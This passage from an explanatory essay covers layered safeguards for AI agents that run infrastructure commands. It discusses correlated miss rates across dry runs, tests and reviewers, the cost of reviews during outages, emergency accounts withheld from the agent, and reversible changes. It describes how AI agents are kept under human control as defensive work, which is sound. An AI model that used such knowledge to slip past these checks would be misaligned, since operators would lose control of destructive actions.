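Suppose an operator uses a rule that checks the dry run, a test in staging and a human reviewer, and each misses 10% of wrong commands. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of wrong commands, so one in 1,000 reaches production.

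If all three safeguards miss the same 100 faulty commands, however, all 100 reach production, and the second and third safeguards have added nothing. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that all three miss the same 50 of the 1,000 faulty commands, and that each misses another 50 independently. Each safeguard still misses 10%, but about 50 faulty commands reach production, whereas multiplying the three miss rates predicts only one.

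Shared causes are common, as with the database and backups that PocketOS kept in one volume. In the fax example, the search of the shop's code, the automated tests and the reviewer all depend on the same collection of code, which doesn't include the accountant's spreadsheet. The 100-day rename reveals the spreadsheet because it relies on what people actually use. Two AI models that review the same staging report also share a cause of error if the report is wrong. Du and colleagues warn of this in diagnosis, where several agents may repeat a claim from a single logbook entry.

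An operator can look for shared causes of failure by feeding deliberately wrong commands to all the safeguards and counting how often they all miss the same one. Confirming a joint miss rate as low as 0.1% would take about 3,000 commands with none missed by all of them. But if three of the first 50 get past every safeguard, the operator knows the safeguards aren't independent.

### Emergencies and the cost of waiting

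Checking a command during an outage costs money because it prolongs the outage. Suppose a shop loses $200 a minute while it is down and a second reviewer needs ten minutes, so the review costs $2,000. If a wrong command could destroy data worth $100,000, the review is worth its cost when it lowers the chance of that loss by more than two percentage points. A review could plausibly do that for a command that deletes or overwrites data, but is unlikely to for one that restarts a web server.

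The operator should set up emergency access before it's needed. One common arrangement is a separate account with wide permissions that a few named people can activate. Activation alerts everyone else, the system logs each command, and the access expires after about an hour. The agent doesn't get this account. It can read logs, suggest a cause and write the command, but a person runs it.

Even then, some steps are quick enough to be worth taking. Checking the server's name takes seconds, and it might have prevented the deletion at GitLab. A snapshot often takes little longer. Moving a directory aside is safer than deleting it, and going back to the previous software version is safer than writing a new fix.

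Engineers also have to add emergency changes to the code. HashiCorp's Terraform has a "refresh-only" mode that updates its records to match changes somebody made during an incident. This mode doesn't change the configuration files, so unless somebody also edits the code, the next ordinary plan will include steps to undo the change.

### Small teams and reversible work

A developer who works alone has no second reviewer, and few small companies will rehearse every change on a clone. The measures that need the least continuing effort are a read-only production account for the agent, a backup with another provider, and a habit of renaming things before deleting them. A lone developer can also wait until the morning after writing a destructive script to approve it, when a mistake may be easier to see.

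HashiCorp recommends automatic approval only for infrastructure that isn't critical, and manual review wherever Terraform can make destructive changes, unless the team can tolerate downtime. A similar division works for other commands. Suppose an agent is asked to raise the number of nginx worker processes on each of a shop's web servers from two to four. It backs up the configuration file, edits it, checks the syntax with `nginx -t` and reloads nginx on one server. If that server still answers correctly after five minutes, the agent continues with the others; otherwise, a program restores the old file. Nobody has to approve the change in advance, but somebody reads the log later.

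The lighter procedure depends on the saved copy of the old file. If the harness can't confirm that the copy exists and that the agent can't overwrite it, the change has to wait for a person.
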